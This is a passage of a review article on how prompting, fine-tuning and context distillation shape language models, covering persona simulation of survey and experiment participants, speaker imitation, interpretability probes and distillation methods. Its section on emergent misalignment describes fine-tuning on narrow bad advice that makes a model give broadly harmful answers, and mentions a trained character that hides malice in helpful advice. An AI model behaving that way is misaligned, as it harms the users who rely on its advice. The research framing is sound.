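Training might teach a model how a person's record relates to an answer. Ahn and colleagues analysed two fine-tuned models released by other groups. Peng and colleagues had trained GPT-4.1 to reproduce the Megastudy participants' earlier survey answers, then tested it on the new studies. Toubia and colleagues had lightly tuned GPT-4.1-mini on the personas of 500 people in Twin-2K-500.

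| Measure | GPT-4.1 on the Megastudy, before and after | GPT-4.1-mini on Twin-2K-500, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, as a share of the human spread | 63% and 93% | 58% and 72% |
| Correlation with people's average answers | 0.77 and 0.59 | 0.70 and 0.29 |
| Question-specific opinions recovered, in points of variance | 4.31 and 1.71 | 5.67 and 0.52 |

After training, both models were worse at predicting which person would give which answer, although the spread of their answers was closer to that of real people. Untuned models tend to give similar answers for everyone, and training largely corrected this in GPT-4.1.

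A small example shows how these results can be consistent. Suppose four people answer 20, 40, 60 and 80. The predictions 47, 49, 51 and 53 have a tenth of the right spread but put everyone in the right order, and their correlation with the real answers is 1. The predictions 40, 80, 20 and 60 have the right average and spread, but their correlation with the real answers is 0. Supervised fine-tuning can produce predictions like the second set, because a model that cannot predict who will answer 20 and who will answer 80 still lowers its loss by giving each answer a probability close to its frequency in the population.

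Part of the damage to GPT-4.1 may have been a side effect of training, because Peng and colleagues report that the tuned model followed instructions less well. Its mean answers differed from people's by 20 points on average, up from 9 before tuning. Two other released sets of the tuned model's predictions, made with different sampling settings, were off by only about 10 points. But they explained 1.61% and 1.85% of the variance in deviations, compared with 3.05% for the untuned model under similar settings, so shifted averages don't fully explain the loss of individual detail.

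The tuned GPT-4.1 still had the full persona in its context during the test, so the result shows the effect of adding fine-tuning to a prompt rather than a matched comparison of the two. It also covers only one way of training. Reproducing Ann's old answers teaches a model what Ann said, but gives it little practice in working out what those answers imply for a question on a different subject. The ridge regression had that practice because it learned from hundreds of people how their records related to their answers to the question under test.

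A language model trained that way might also do better, though perhaps only on questions that other people have already answered. After supervised fine-tuning on 170 of the 210 social science experiments in the SocSci210 collection, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters explained 7.57% of the variance in those studies and 0.73% in the other 40. An untuned GPT-4o-mini explained 1.50% and 1.77%, respectively. Some of the 7.57% may come from memorised answers. These results suggest that such training could help a researcher who has surveyed part of a population estimate the rest, but could not replace the survey.

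### Psychology experiments with 208,000 participants

A much larger study also found that describing a person hardly helps. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a dataset of about 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Each record is a transcript of a whole session, with the instructions, what the participant saw and what the participant did. Binz and colleagues measured the probability a model assigned to each response, and treated a model as more human-like if its loss on these responses was lower.

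Researchers tested personas by putting a short interview before the transcript, with the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores where known. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, and even 0.2 is usually considered small. It was no larger in experiments on how behaviour changes with age, where a participant's age should matter.

This result may not generalise far, for two reasons. Many of the experiments involve tasks such as deciding whether "seaplane" is a word, and nationality or education may do little to predict such choices. The transcript also contains the participant's earlier responses, so by the middle of a session the model has better evidence about the person than a demographic description could give. The result fits Ahn and colleagues' finding that people's earlier answers to a question recover 58% of their stable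 question-specific opinions, while a persona prompt recovers about 10%.

Binz and colleagues' main finding is that base models predicted people better than versions trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images, in almost every comparison. The average loss in human likeness was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

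Binz and colleagues found that the trained models predicted people's choices correctly less often than before training. Greater certainty alone can't explain this, because it would raise the models' loss when people behave unpredictably but leave the models' most probable answers unchanged. A likelier explanation is that developers train assistants to give correct answers, while people often give incorrect ones. This fits the finding that the gap was largest in reasoning and language experiments. The gap is also a practical problem for simulating people, because companies generally offer their strongest models only as trained assistants.

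Further training can make a model more human-like. Centaur, which was fine-tuned on part of the Psych-201 data, predicted people better than before on tasks it had not trained on, by 0.28 standard deviations. But it did not become noticeably better at telling people apart. On the Megastudy, given a summary of each person's psychology, Centaur explained 0.20% of the variance in deviations, compared with 0.18% for a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

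### Sounding like a particular speaker

Fine-tuning looks much better when the aim is to imitate how someone talks. For *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) collected transcripts of public meetings of an American court, an American school board and a New Zealand council. They fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS models with 70 to 120 billion weights to produce speakers' turns, then used them to simulate whole meetings. In one version of the data, each turn began with tags for what the speaker was doing, such as proposing a motion.

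Classifiers trained to recognise each speaker scored the results. The "fool rate" is the share of a simulated speaker's turns that the classifier accepts as real. With tags and a full system prompt, it averaged 32% for untuned models and 64% for tuned ones. Paid online workers who tried to tell real excerpts from simulated ones were right less than half the time.

The full prompt contained a description of the speaker, some example turns, statistics on the speaker's habits (such as how often they ask questions), the topics of the meeting and an instruction to play the part. Merrill and Srivastava then removed different pieces:

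| System prompt | Fool rate, untuned models | Fool rate, tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 32% | 64% |
| Without the statistics | 32% | 89% |
| Without the example turns | 30% | 85% |
| Without description, examples or statistics | 32% | 70% |
| Without the meeting topics | 17% | 49% |
| No system prompt | 9% | 34% |

In Merrill and Srivastava's tests, removing everything that described the speaker did not change the fool rate of untuned models, as long as the prompt still gave the setting and told the model whom to play. The rate fell sharply only when the meeting topics or the entire prompt was missing. Merrill and Srivastava conclude that untuned models depend heavily on persona cues, but their figures support this only for the prompt as a whole.

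Tuned models, by contrast, did better with less persona text. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that extra detail repeats or contradicts what the model has already learned about a speaker. But removing either the statistics or the examples helped a lot, while removing all the persona text helped only a little. The description therefore seems to have been useful, and the harm seems to have come from using examples and statistics together. Tuned models still needed some prompt, since without one they did only about as well as untuned models with the full prompt.

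These results do not contradict the survey findings, because the two tests measure different things. A classifier that recognises the school board chair's phrasing does not check whether the chair would hold the opinion expressed, which is what the survey models got wrong. The chair alone provided more than 3,300 turns, and phrases that recur in them will recur in new turns too. Similarly, in the invented languages that Ghosh and colleagues used, every example provided more evidence about the same rules.

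### Personality profiles

Personality questionnaires fall between manner and simulation. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Gemma and Llama models and GPT-3.5 on about 2,100 personal essays. Each essay's author had been classed as high or low on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which gives 32 possible profiles. The researchers then prompted the models to answer a standard questionnaire as someone with a given profile.

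Fine-tuning reduced the variance of the questionnaire answers by about 15% to 33%. Rajput and colleagues take this as a sign of stability, since earlier work had found that answers change with the wording of the prompt. But they calculated the variance over all 32 profiles, so it would also fall if tuned models gave more similar answers for different profiles, which would be a fault.

The tuned models rarely produced the profile they were meant to have. No model matched more than three of the 32 profiles on all five traits, and guessing would match one on average. Gemma-7B matched three with the prompt alone and two after supervised fine-tuning on the essays. With so few cases, these differences mean little, since guessing would match at least three profiles about 8% of the time.

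Scores for single traits had looked much better, but Rajput and colleagues argue that such scores overstate success, and simple arithmetic supports them. If a model gets each trait right 62% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right only 9% of the time (0.62⁵), or about three profiles in 32. Guessing would get a single trait right 50% of the time, so 62% is only 12 percentage points better than chance.

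Rajput and colleagues blame the essays, because people wrote freely and often revealed little about a given trait. For example, the tuned GPT-3.5 labelled one author an extravert after reading about a great night out, but the dataset lists that author as an introvert. The researchers recommend training on people's responses to specific situations instead. The survey results suggest something similar, since both the interviews and people's own earlier answers worked best when they were closely related to the question the model had to answer.

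## Measurements inside the network

The experiments described so far judged models by what they wrote. Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, so some researchers also examine the activations that produce them.

### Reading and changing activations

At each layer, a token's activations form a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The simplest way to study these vectors is to compare them across inputs, for example by cosine similarity. This is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If a layer's vectors for positive film reviews all have similarities close to 1 with each other and close to −1 with the vectors for negative reviews, the layer separates positive reviews from negative ones.

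A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, trained to predict something about the input, such as whether a review is positive. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it.

Researchers have to change the model's computation to find out what it uses. Each attention layer contains several heads, which attend to earlier tokens separately. Researchers can switch off a head by replacing its output with zeros, or with its average output over many inputs, and see whether accuracy falls.

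They can also add or remove a direction. If h is a vector of activations and v is a direction of length 1, adding v with strength c gives h + cv, and removing it gives h − (v · h)v. For h = (3, 2) and v = (1, 0), adding v with strength 4 gives (7, 2), and removing it gives (0, 2). They use a random direction as a control, because any large enough disturbance can change what a model writes.

### Two numbers and a meaningless label

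In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama3-8B the same examples in the same order under both methods. Each example was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, labelled "Baz" or "Rud" according to which side of a straight line it fell on in the 100 by 100 grid of possible pairs. The researchers used up to 200 examples per label, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model for each number of examples, and tested it on all 10,000 pairs.

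Prompting and fine-tuning reached similar accuracy at a similar speed, but the fine-tuned model was more confident and the two made different mistakes. With few examples, the prompted model relied on repeated values, so if (30, 72) was Baz, it tended to give the same label to other pairs with 30 or 72 in the same position. It also favoured the diagonal, as if the task were to say which number is larger. Its answers fitted a line that was too steep when the true line was at 30° and too shallow when it was at 60°. Fine-tuning also did best with lines at 0°, 45° and 90°, but it was less biased towards the diagonal.

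When the labels Baz and Rud strictly alternated in the prompt, the model gave every new pair the label that came next in the pattern, regardless of the numbers. It did so even when the prompt had already given that pair the other label. This happened with all ten sets of examples the researchers tried, but a pattern that repeated only every eight labels had little or no effect. A developer might alternate positive and negative reviews to keep a prompt balanced, so a random order seems safer, although the effect may be weaker with meaningful labels.

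Confavreux and colleagues then compared the activations at the last token for different inputs. The early layers looked similar under both methods. By the middle layers, the fine-tuned model's activations had collapsed into two groups, one for each label, that pointed in opposite directions. The prompted model's activations differed from input to input in every layer. Pairs that appeared in its context also had similar activations, whatever their labels. LoRA weakened the collapse, but it was still closer to full fine-tuning than to prompting. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast.

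Confavreux and colleagues describe the collapse as suppressing features that the task doesn't need, and suggest that this may be why fine-tuning sometimes generalises worse from few examples. Cosine similarity can't show that those features are gone. Suppose a layer represents a film review with two numbers, one for verdict and one for genre. A positive comedy is (1, 1) and a positive horror film is (1, −1), so their similarity is 0. If training triples only the first number, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their similarity rises to 0.8, although the layer still holds the genre. The researchers didn't test whether altering the activations changed the errors, and they acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational.

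The same leanings appeared in other prompted models, including Gemma3-27B. They were weaker, and the models learned more slowly, when adjectives ordered from "Abysmal" to "Amazing" replaced the numbers. But the evidence for the collapse comes only from models with 8 billion weights sorting pairs of numbers. Larger models may not collapse in the same way, and models of any size may not do so when they have to write an answer in ordinary language.

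### Exam questions and a larger model

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They either put five examples in the prompt or fine-tuned with LoRA until accuracy was about the same. Fine-tuning used more questions than a prompt contained, so the data were not matched.

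They grouped the activations at the last token into clusters and checked whether the clusters matched the questions' subjects or the correct letters, A to D. Their score, the adjusted Rand index, is 0 for no match and 1 for a perfect one:

| Model | Match with subject in early layers, prompted | Match with answer in late layers, prompted | Match with answer in late layers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
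| Llama3-8B | 0.82 | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | below 0.05 | about 0.20 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | about 0.45 |

Without examples, the match with subject was below 0.27 in all three models. Fine-tuning left the early layers much as they were and mainly changed the second half of the network, where it grouped questions by answer. The high scores for subject may be partly due to the prompts. The five examples seem to have come from the same subject as the question, so two chemistry prompts would have shared much of their text.

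In the two smaller models, fine-tuning sorted inputs by answer and prompting did not, which resembles what Confavreux and colleagues found. In Llama3-70B, prompting sorted them almost as strongly as fine-tuning did. Doimo and colleagues conclude that the two methods become more alike as models get larger and more accurate. The evidence comes mostly from one model, with a weaker trend in Llama2-70B, but it is a good reason not to assume that the collapse distinguishes fine-tuning from prompting in today's largest models.

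### Heads that carry the task

Comparing activations does not show how a prompted model gets from its examples to an answer. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) looked for the attention heads responsible in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, using simple tasks such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital.

For each task, researchers recorded every attention head's average output on prompts with correct examples. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. They kept the ten of the 448 heads with the largest effect. The sum of these heads' average outputs is the task's function vector.

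Adding the vector about a third of the way through the network raised GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8% on prompts with shuffled answers, and from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts with no examples. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy with no examples rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The researchers tested only questions that the model could answer with ten correct examples, so these figures measure how much of the prompt's effect the vector reproduced. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "The word 'x', means", where x is a real word, with the opposite of x 55.2% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it.

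The function vector is an average over many prompts, so it can't contain the answer to a new question. It also had little effect in the late layers, which suggests that it starts a computation that later layers carry out. This fits the idea that examples often help a model recognise a task it can already do. The same vector works for every question, whereas the exact weight changes that reproduce a prompt differ from question to question.

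But these are one-word tasks that the models already knew, and the method has not worked equally well on newer models. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) covers Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion weights. The vectors mostly had an effect only at the colon before the answer, and they captured less of a task when it combined unrelated parts. On Gemma 3, the researchers could not get function vectors to replace the examples at all.

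### Function vectors and copying

An older account attributes in-context learning mainly to induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If "Marie Curie" appears in a text and "Marie" appears again later, an induction head makes "Curie" more likely to come next.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) supports this account with ablations in small models. It measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near the start. On this measure, switching off most of the other heads seemed to improve in-context learning, probably because context helps a model more once it has become worse at ordinary prediction.

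Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, measuring accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in the prompt. Switching off either kind lowered accuracy, but some heads scored highly as both. In models above a billion weights, switching off induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads did about as little damage as switching off random heads. Switching off function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size.

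On the older measure, induction heads mattered more in most of the models. Predicting the next token of a long document is a different ability from working out a task from ten examples, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

The two kinds of head may also be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but no function-vector heads became induction heads.

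Switching off a whole group of attention heads shows only their net effect, which can hide differences between them. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that in three Pythia models, some of the heads that respond to the examples' labels support the correct answer and others oppose it. All these experiments concern prompting, so they don't show whether fine-tuning works through the same heads.

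### Recognising and counting in a two-layer transformer

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer small enough to trace in full. They used sequences of ten symbols generated by a fixed number of Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one.

The model can predict such a sequence well in two ways. It can count what followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. Or it can work out which training chain the sequence comes from and use the probabilities stored in its weights for that chain. The second method needs fewer symbols but fails on unfamiliar chains.

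The transformer learned to recognise its training chains when there were fewer than about 94. With more, it formed an induction head, counted, and could handle new chains. But with up to roughly 7,000 chains, by the researchers' estimate, further training eventually made it lose this ability and go back to recognising its training chains.

To recognise a chain, the network encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols and averages the codes over the sequence. It then combines this average with the current symbol to make a prediction. The average works much like a function vector. When Gibson and colleagues took the average from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another chain, the network used the first chain's probabilities.

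The threshold of 94 depends on which circuit learns faster. Slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and identifying the current chain in the network's input raised it about tenfold. So whether a model learns from its context or recognises something familiar may depend on how fast each circuit learns early in training, as well as on the variety of the data.

This is a concrete example of the difference between task learning and task recognition that Pan and colleagues found in language models. When both circuits form, the induction head forms first, as in the Pythia models. But a two-layer network that reads ten symbols is much simpler than a language model. Gibson and colleagues also show that the averaging circuit can sometimes predict unfamiliar chains, so finding a task vector in a language model doesn't prove that the model is recalling a stored task.

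### A preference probe across personas

A similar question for persona prompts is whether a model represents each persona separately or uses the same activations for all of them. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose repeatedly between two tasks at a time, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story. They turned the choices into a preference score for each task, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the activations. For the default persona, the probe's predictions on new tasks correlated at 0.87 with the actual scores.

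They then used the same probe on prompted personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character. The evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the default persona's, but the probe's predictions for the evil persona had a correlation of +0.24 with that persona's actual preferences. This suggests that the probe had learned more than what the default persona likes. The researchers also trained a probe on each of seven personas, including the default one. Every probe predicted every other persona's preferences better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would suggest.

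The probe's direction also affected choices. The researchers added it to the activations for the first task's text and subtracted it from those for the second's. Moving from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive raised the chance that the model chose the first task from about 5% to 95%, averaged over six personas.

Gilg and colleagues got a very different result when they trained a persona into the weights. They fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples, half of them a sadist's responses and half bad medical or financial advice. The default persona's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of +0.05 with the default persona's preferences. For prompted personas, these correlations were typically 0.4 to 0.7. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning created preferences with a partly separate structure.

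That comparison exaggerates the difference. The values of 0.4 to 0.7 come from Gemma, a smaller model with a different design. They are also typical of prompted personas in general, while the evil persona, the closest match for a sadist, scored 0.24. The sadist preferred many of the topics that the default persona avoids, so a probe that tracked only the default persona's preferences might have scored well below −0.10. The researchers also measured the sadist's preferences with a sadist persona prompt in place, so this was not a test of training alone.

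In their tests on a third model, Llama-3.1-8B, the probe did transfer to personas in the weights. They used eleven characters that another group had trained into the model with LoRA, and the default model's probe predicted each character's preferences better than the baseline did. One of these characters hides malice in helpful advice. Its preferences had a correlation of −0.14 with the default model's, but the probe's predictions still correlated positively with its actual preferences. The failure on Qwen may therefore be due to the model, the persona or the way it was trained.

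### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) asks whether this broad misbehaviour depends on something present in the model before fine-tuning.

Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any such training, on the same response after each of two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf used the differences from many responses to find a subspace (a small set of directions) for each of four subjects, including code and sports. The subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random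 ones, so Nadaf combined them into a shared persona subspace.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice and intervened in several ways. Another language model judged the answers to unrelated questions:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Remove the subspace from the weight updates | 26.6% | 26.7% with ordinary updates |
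| Add the subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning | up to 45.4% | none with a random vector |

In the experiment with the activations, ordinary fine-tuning gave a rate of 27.7%. Adding the subspace at increasing strengths gave rates of 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent.

Removing the subspace from the weight updates had no effect, probably because some layers already write into it. Training can change the inputs to those layers so that they write more into the subspace, even though their own weights never move in that direction.

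Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model wrote its answers, eliminated about 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%). The trained behaviour may also work through other directions, or removal may be less effective at this stage.

The most striking result, the fall to 0.0%, has a serious weakness. The model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training data, and its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero. If it never learned to give that advice, it had no bad behaviour to generalise to other subjects. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character. The random subspace was also a limited control because, although it had the same number of directions, it may have carried much less of the model's activity.

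Adding the subspace avoids this problem, but the reckless answers it produces are less surprising, since it was derived from descriptions of a reckless speaker. Together, the experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning on bad advice uses activations that a persona prompt can also produce. They tested only one model, which had already been instruction-tuned, so they don't show whether the subspace came from pretraining.

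### Whether the two persona studies conflict

Gilg and colleagues measured something different from Nadaf, which may explain why their results suggest that fine-tuning builds a new persona while Nadaf's suggest that it uses an existing one. Their preference probe ranks tasks by how strongly a persona prefers them, whereas Nadaf's subspace separates a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Fine-tuning could use the existing directions for recklessness and still change how the model represents its preferences among thousands of tasks.

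A failed probe is also weaker evidence than a successful intervention. The probe is one fixed direction, and fine-tuning could shift the activations enough to make its predictions unreliable while the model still used most of the mechanisms behind the persona. Nadaf's result is also consistent with fine-tuning creating new structure, because removing the subspace after training left about two-thirds of the misalignment.

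The evidence therefore doesn't support a simple rule that prompts reuse a model's personas and fine-tuning creates new ones. The Llama characters count against it, as do Nadaf's experiments, which also used LoRA. A direct test would produce the same persona in one model, once with a prompt and once by training, and apply both the preference probe and the subspace interventions to each version.

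## Training a model to behave as it does with a prompt

Context distillation trains a model to respond without a prompt as it would with one. The prompt can be a persona, a list of instructions, some worked examples or a news article. The weight changes that would exactly reproduce a prompt's effect differ from query to query. Context distillation directly tests how much of that effect a single set of weights can hold.

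The method uses two copies of a model: a teacher that receives the prompt and the question, and a student that receives only the question. They start with the same weights, so any difference between their outputs comes from the prompt. Training changes the student's weights to reduce this difference.

Suppose the teacher has the eight labelled film reviews in its context and assigns a new review probabilities of 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative". The student has no examples and assigns 0.5 to each. Ordinary fine-tuning would push the student's probability for the correct label towards 1, which requires knowing that label. Distillation pushes the student's probability for "positive" towards the teacher's 0.9, so the developer can use unlabelled reviews.

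### Measuring the difference

The usual measure of the difference is the KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) ln(P(i) / Q(i))

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. With the teacher as P and the student as Q, the film review gives 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04. It reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same.

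The KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. With the student as P and the teacher as Q, the starting value is 0.51 instead of 0.37. Researchers call it forward KL when the teacher comes first and reverse KL when the student comes first.

### The first versions

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced context distillation to avoid the overhead of a long prompt. The prompt in that paper contained 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate.

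Askell and colleagues took passages from a large body of text, computed a teacher model's probabilities for each token with the prompt's conversations in its context, and trained a student model to give the same probabilities without them. Fine-tuning on the conversations would have taught something different. If a prompt contains the numbers from 1 to 63, a model predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning a model on that list makes it assign a higher probability to such lists, but doesn't make it predict 64 at the start of a new text.

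The student did about as well as the prompted model on many of the tests, but not all. People who chatted with both preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost something.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, extended the method to instructions, examples and written reasoning. On ten language tasks, a model with 11 billion weights scored 9.0 without instructions, 43.4 with them and 34.7 after distillation. The distilled model kept about three-quarters of the prompt's benefit while using one-eleventh as many tokens per question.

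Snell and colleagues also came close to a matched comparison. They used the same examples in a prompt, for ordinary fine-tuning and for distillation, on a task that involves turning English questions into database queries. These are the percentages of correct queries:

| Method | Four examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Examples in the prompt | 27.7 | 28.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.4 | 18.9 |
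| Distillation | 22.1 | 27.9 |

With eight examples, distillation recovered almost all of the prompt's effect, while ordinary fine-tuning recovered about two-thirds. The weights could evidently hold what the prompt provided, so ordinary fine-tuning fell short because of how it used the examples. The comparison isn't fully matched, because the distilled student also trained on extra questions that the model had generated.

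### Letting the student write the answers

In these early versions, the student learned from text that it had not written. When it later writes its own answer, one unusual word can lead it into a passage unlike anything in its training. On-policy distillation avoids this by training the student on its own answers. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, describe the procedure, which repeats four steps:

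1. The student reads a question without the prompt and writes a complete answer.
2. The teacher reads the prompt, the question and the student's answer. At each position in the answer, it computes the probabilities for the next token.
3. The software calculates the reverse KL divergence at each position, using only the 256 tokens that the student considers most probable, and averages it over the answer.
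4. Training changes the student's weights to lower this average. Tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student did become more probable, and tokens that it finds less likely become less probable.

Forward and reverse KL can rank two students differently when neither matches the teacher exactly. Suppose the right diagnosis is influenza, and the teacher assigns probabilities of 49.5% each to "flu" and "influenza" and 1% to "cold". One student assigns a third to each word. Another assigns 98% to "flu" and 1% to each of the others. Forward KL is lower for the first student, while reverse KL is lower for the second.

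| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| A third for each word | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 98% for "flu" | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL heavily penalises the second student for almost never using "influenza", a word the teacher often uses. Reverse KL penalises the first student for often choosing "cold", which the teacher rarely does. Ye and colleagues prefer reverse KL because a small student may be unable to copy everything the teacher does, and should then concentrate on answers to which the teacher assigns high probability.

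They tested the method on system prompts that other researchers had optimised for medical questions and for detecting harmful text. For mathematics and games, the prompt was a list of lessons that the model had written after earlier attempts, such as advice to look for repeating patterns in remainders. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Task and model | No prompt | Prompt | Older distillation | On-policy distillation |
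|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Harmful text, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Sokoban (a puzzle game), Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

On-policy distillation usually did best, but some of its leads over the older method were small. The medical test had 500 questions, so a gap of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. For mathematics and the games, Ye and colleagues saved the model every two steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy, which makes the trained models look slightly better than they are.

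The comparison also doesn't show whether reverse KL helped, because the older method differed in both the direction of the KL and the source of the answers. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) also trained the student on its own answers, and found that forward KL worked best, although their theory pointed to reverse KL.

Keeping the teacher fixed mattered more. Accuracy on Sokoban was 53.9% with a fixed teacher but 18.8% when the teacher's weights changed along with the student's, presumably because each copy could pick up the other's errors.

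### Why the student can beat the prompted model

The student outscored its prompted teacher in every row of the table, by almost ten points for Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions. This seems odd, since the loss contains no correct answers and is lowest when the student copies the teacher.

Unlike the prompted model, however, the student practises on many questions. Training ran for 50 steps of 128 questions each, or 6,400 answers. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the student another way to learn, so the result doesn't compare prompting and training on equal terms. The teacher's mistakes may vary from one question to the next, while the useful effects of the prompt recur. Because the student uses the same weights for every question, it would then learn mostly the useful effects, much as training on reasoning traces could average out random errors in the digits.

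A matched test would also give the prompted model the practice questions. The closest result is in mathematics, where Ye and colleagues put earlier problems and the model's own solutions in the prompt, and accuracy fell from 75.1% to 70.5%. When the prompt instead contained short lessons drawn from such solutions, accuracy rose to 77.4%. So a prompted model may be unable to benefit from raw practice as a trained one does.

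### A stronger test of prompting

In *UniSD*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by on-policy distillation, with the reference answer to each training question in the teacher's context. Their full method also has the teacher score each answer with other solved examples in its context, and gives less weight to tokens where the scores disagree.

For comparison, the untrained model was prompted with similar examples, random examples or instructions derived from examples. It averaged 69.0% over six benchmarks with the best of these kinds of prompt and 67.9% without any of them, while the distilled model averaged 73.3%.

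Prompting with similar examples beat distillation on one benchmark, ScienceQA, by 86.2% to 85.0%. On a test of calling software tools, the best prompt scored 67.6% and distillation 77.9%. On HumanEval, a programming test, few-shot prompts lowered the score from 80.5% to 76.2% or 73.8%, while distillation raised it to 83.5%. Example programs may mislead the model because similar programs can need different code.

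Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 68.3%, slightly less than the best prompt, so the advantage over prompting came from this kind of distillation rather than from training in general. Each prompt held only a few examples, whereas training used reference answers for the whole training set. The comparison also did not include a prompt optimiser such as GEPA.

### When the prompt adds little

How useful the teacher is depends on its prompt. Snell and colleagues gave the teacher explanations of why answers were right or wrong, and found that students gained most on the tasks where the explanations had helped the teacher most (a correlation of 0.75).

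In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) had Qwen3 models try mathematics problems under several instructions, such as one to look for symmetry. They combined reinforcement learning with distillation, which trained the models to produce their correct answers without the instructions. This improved the 1.7-billion-weight model's results by 5.0% over reinforcement learning alone, but didn't help the 4-billion-weight model, for which the instructions hadn't made any more problems solvable. Much of the smaller model's gain may have come from training with varied instructions, since adding distillation to that training made a smaller and less certain difference.

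Training can also pass a prompt's faults on to the model. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the standard loss treats the prompted teacher as the complete solution and cannot separate useful changes in the teacher's answers from harmful ones.

### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can damage abilities the model already had. Distillation should do less damage because its targets are the model's own probabilities. Where the prompt makes no difference, the teacher and student assign the same probabilities, so there is nothing to learn. Ordinary fine-tuning instead pushes the probability of every word in the reference answer towards 1, even where another word would be just as good.

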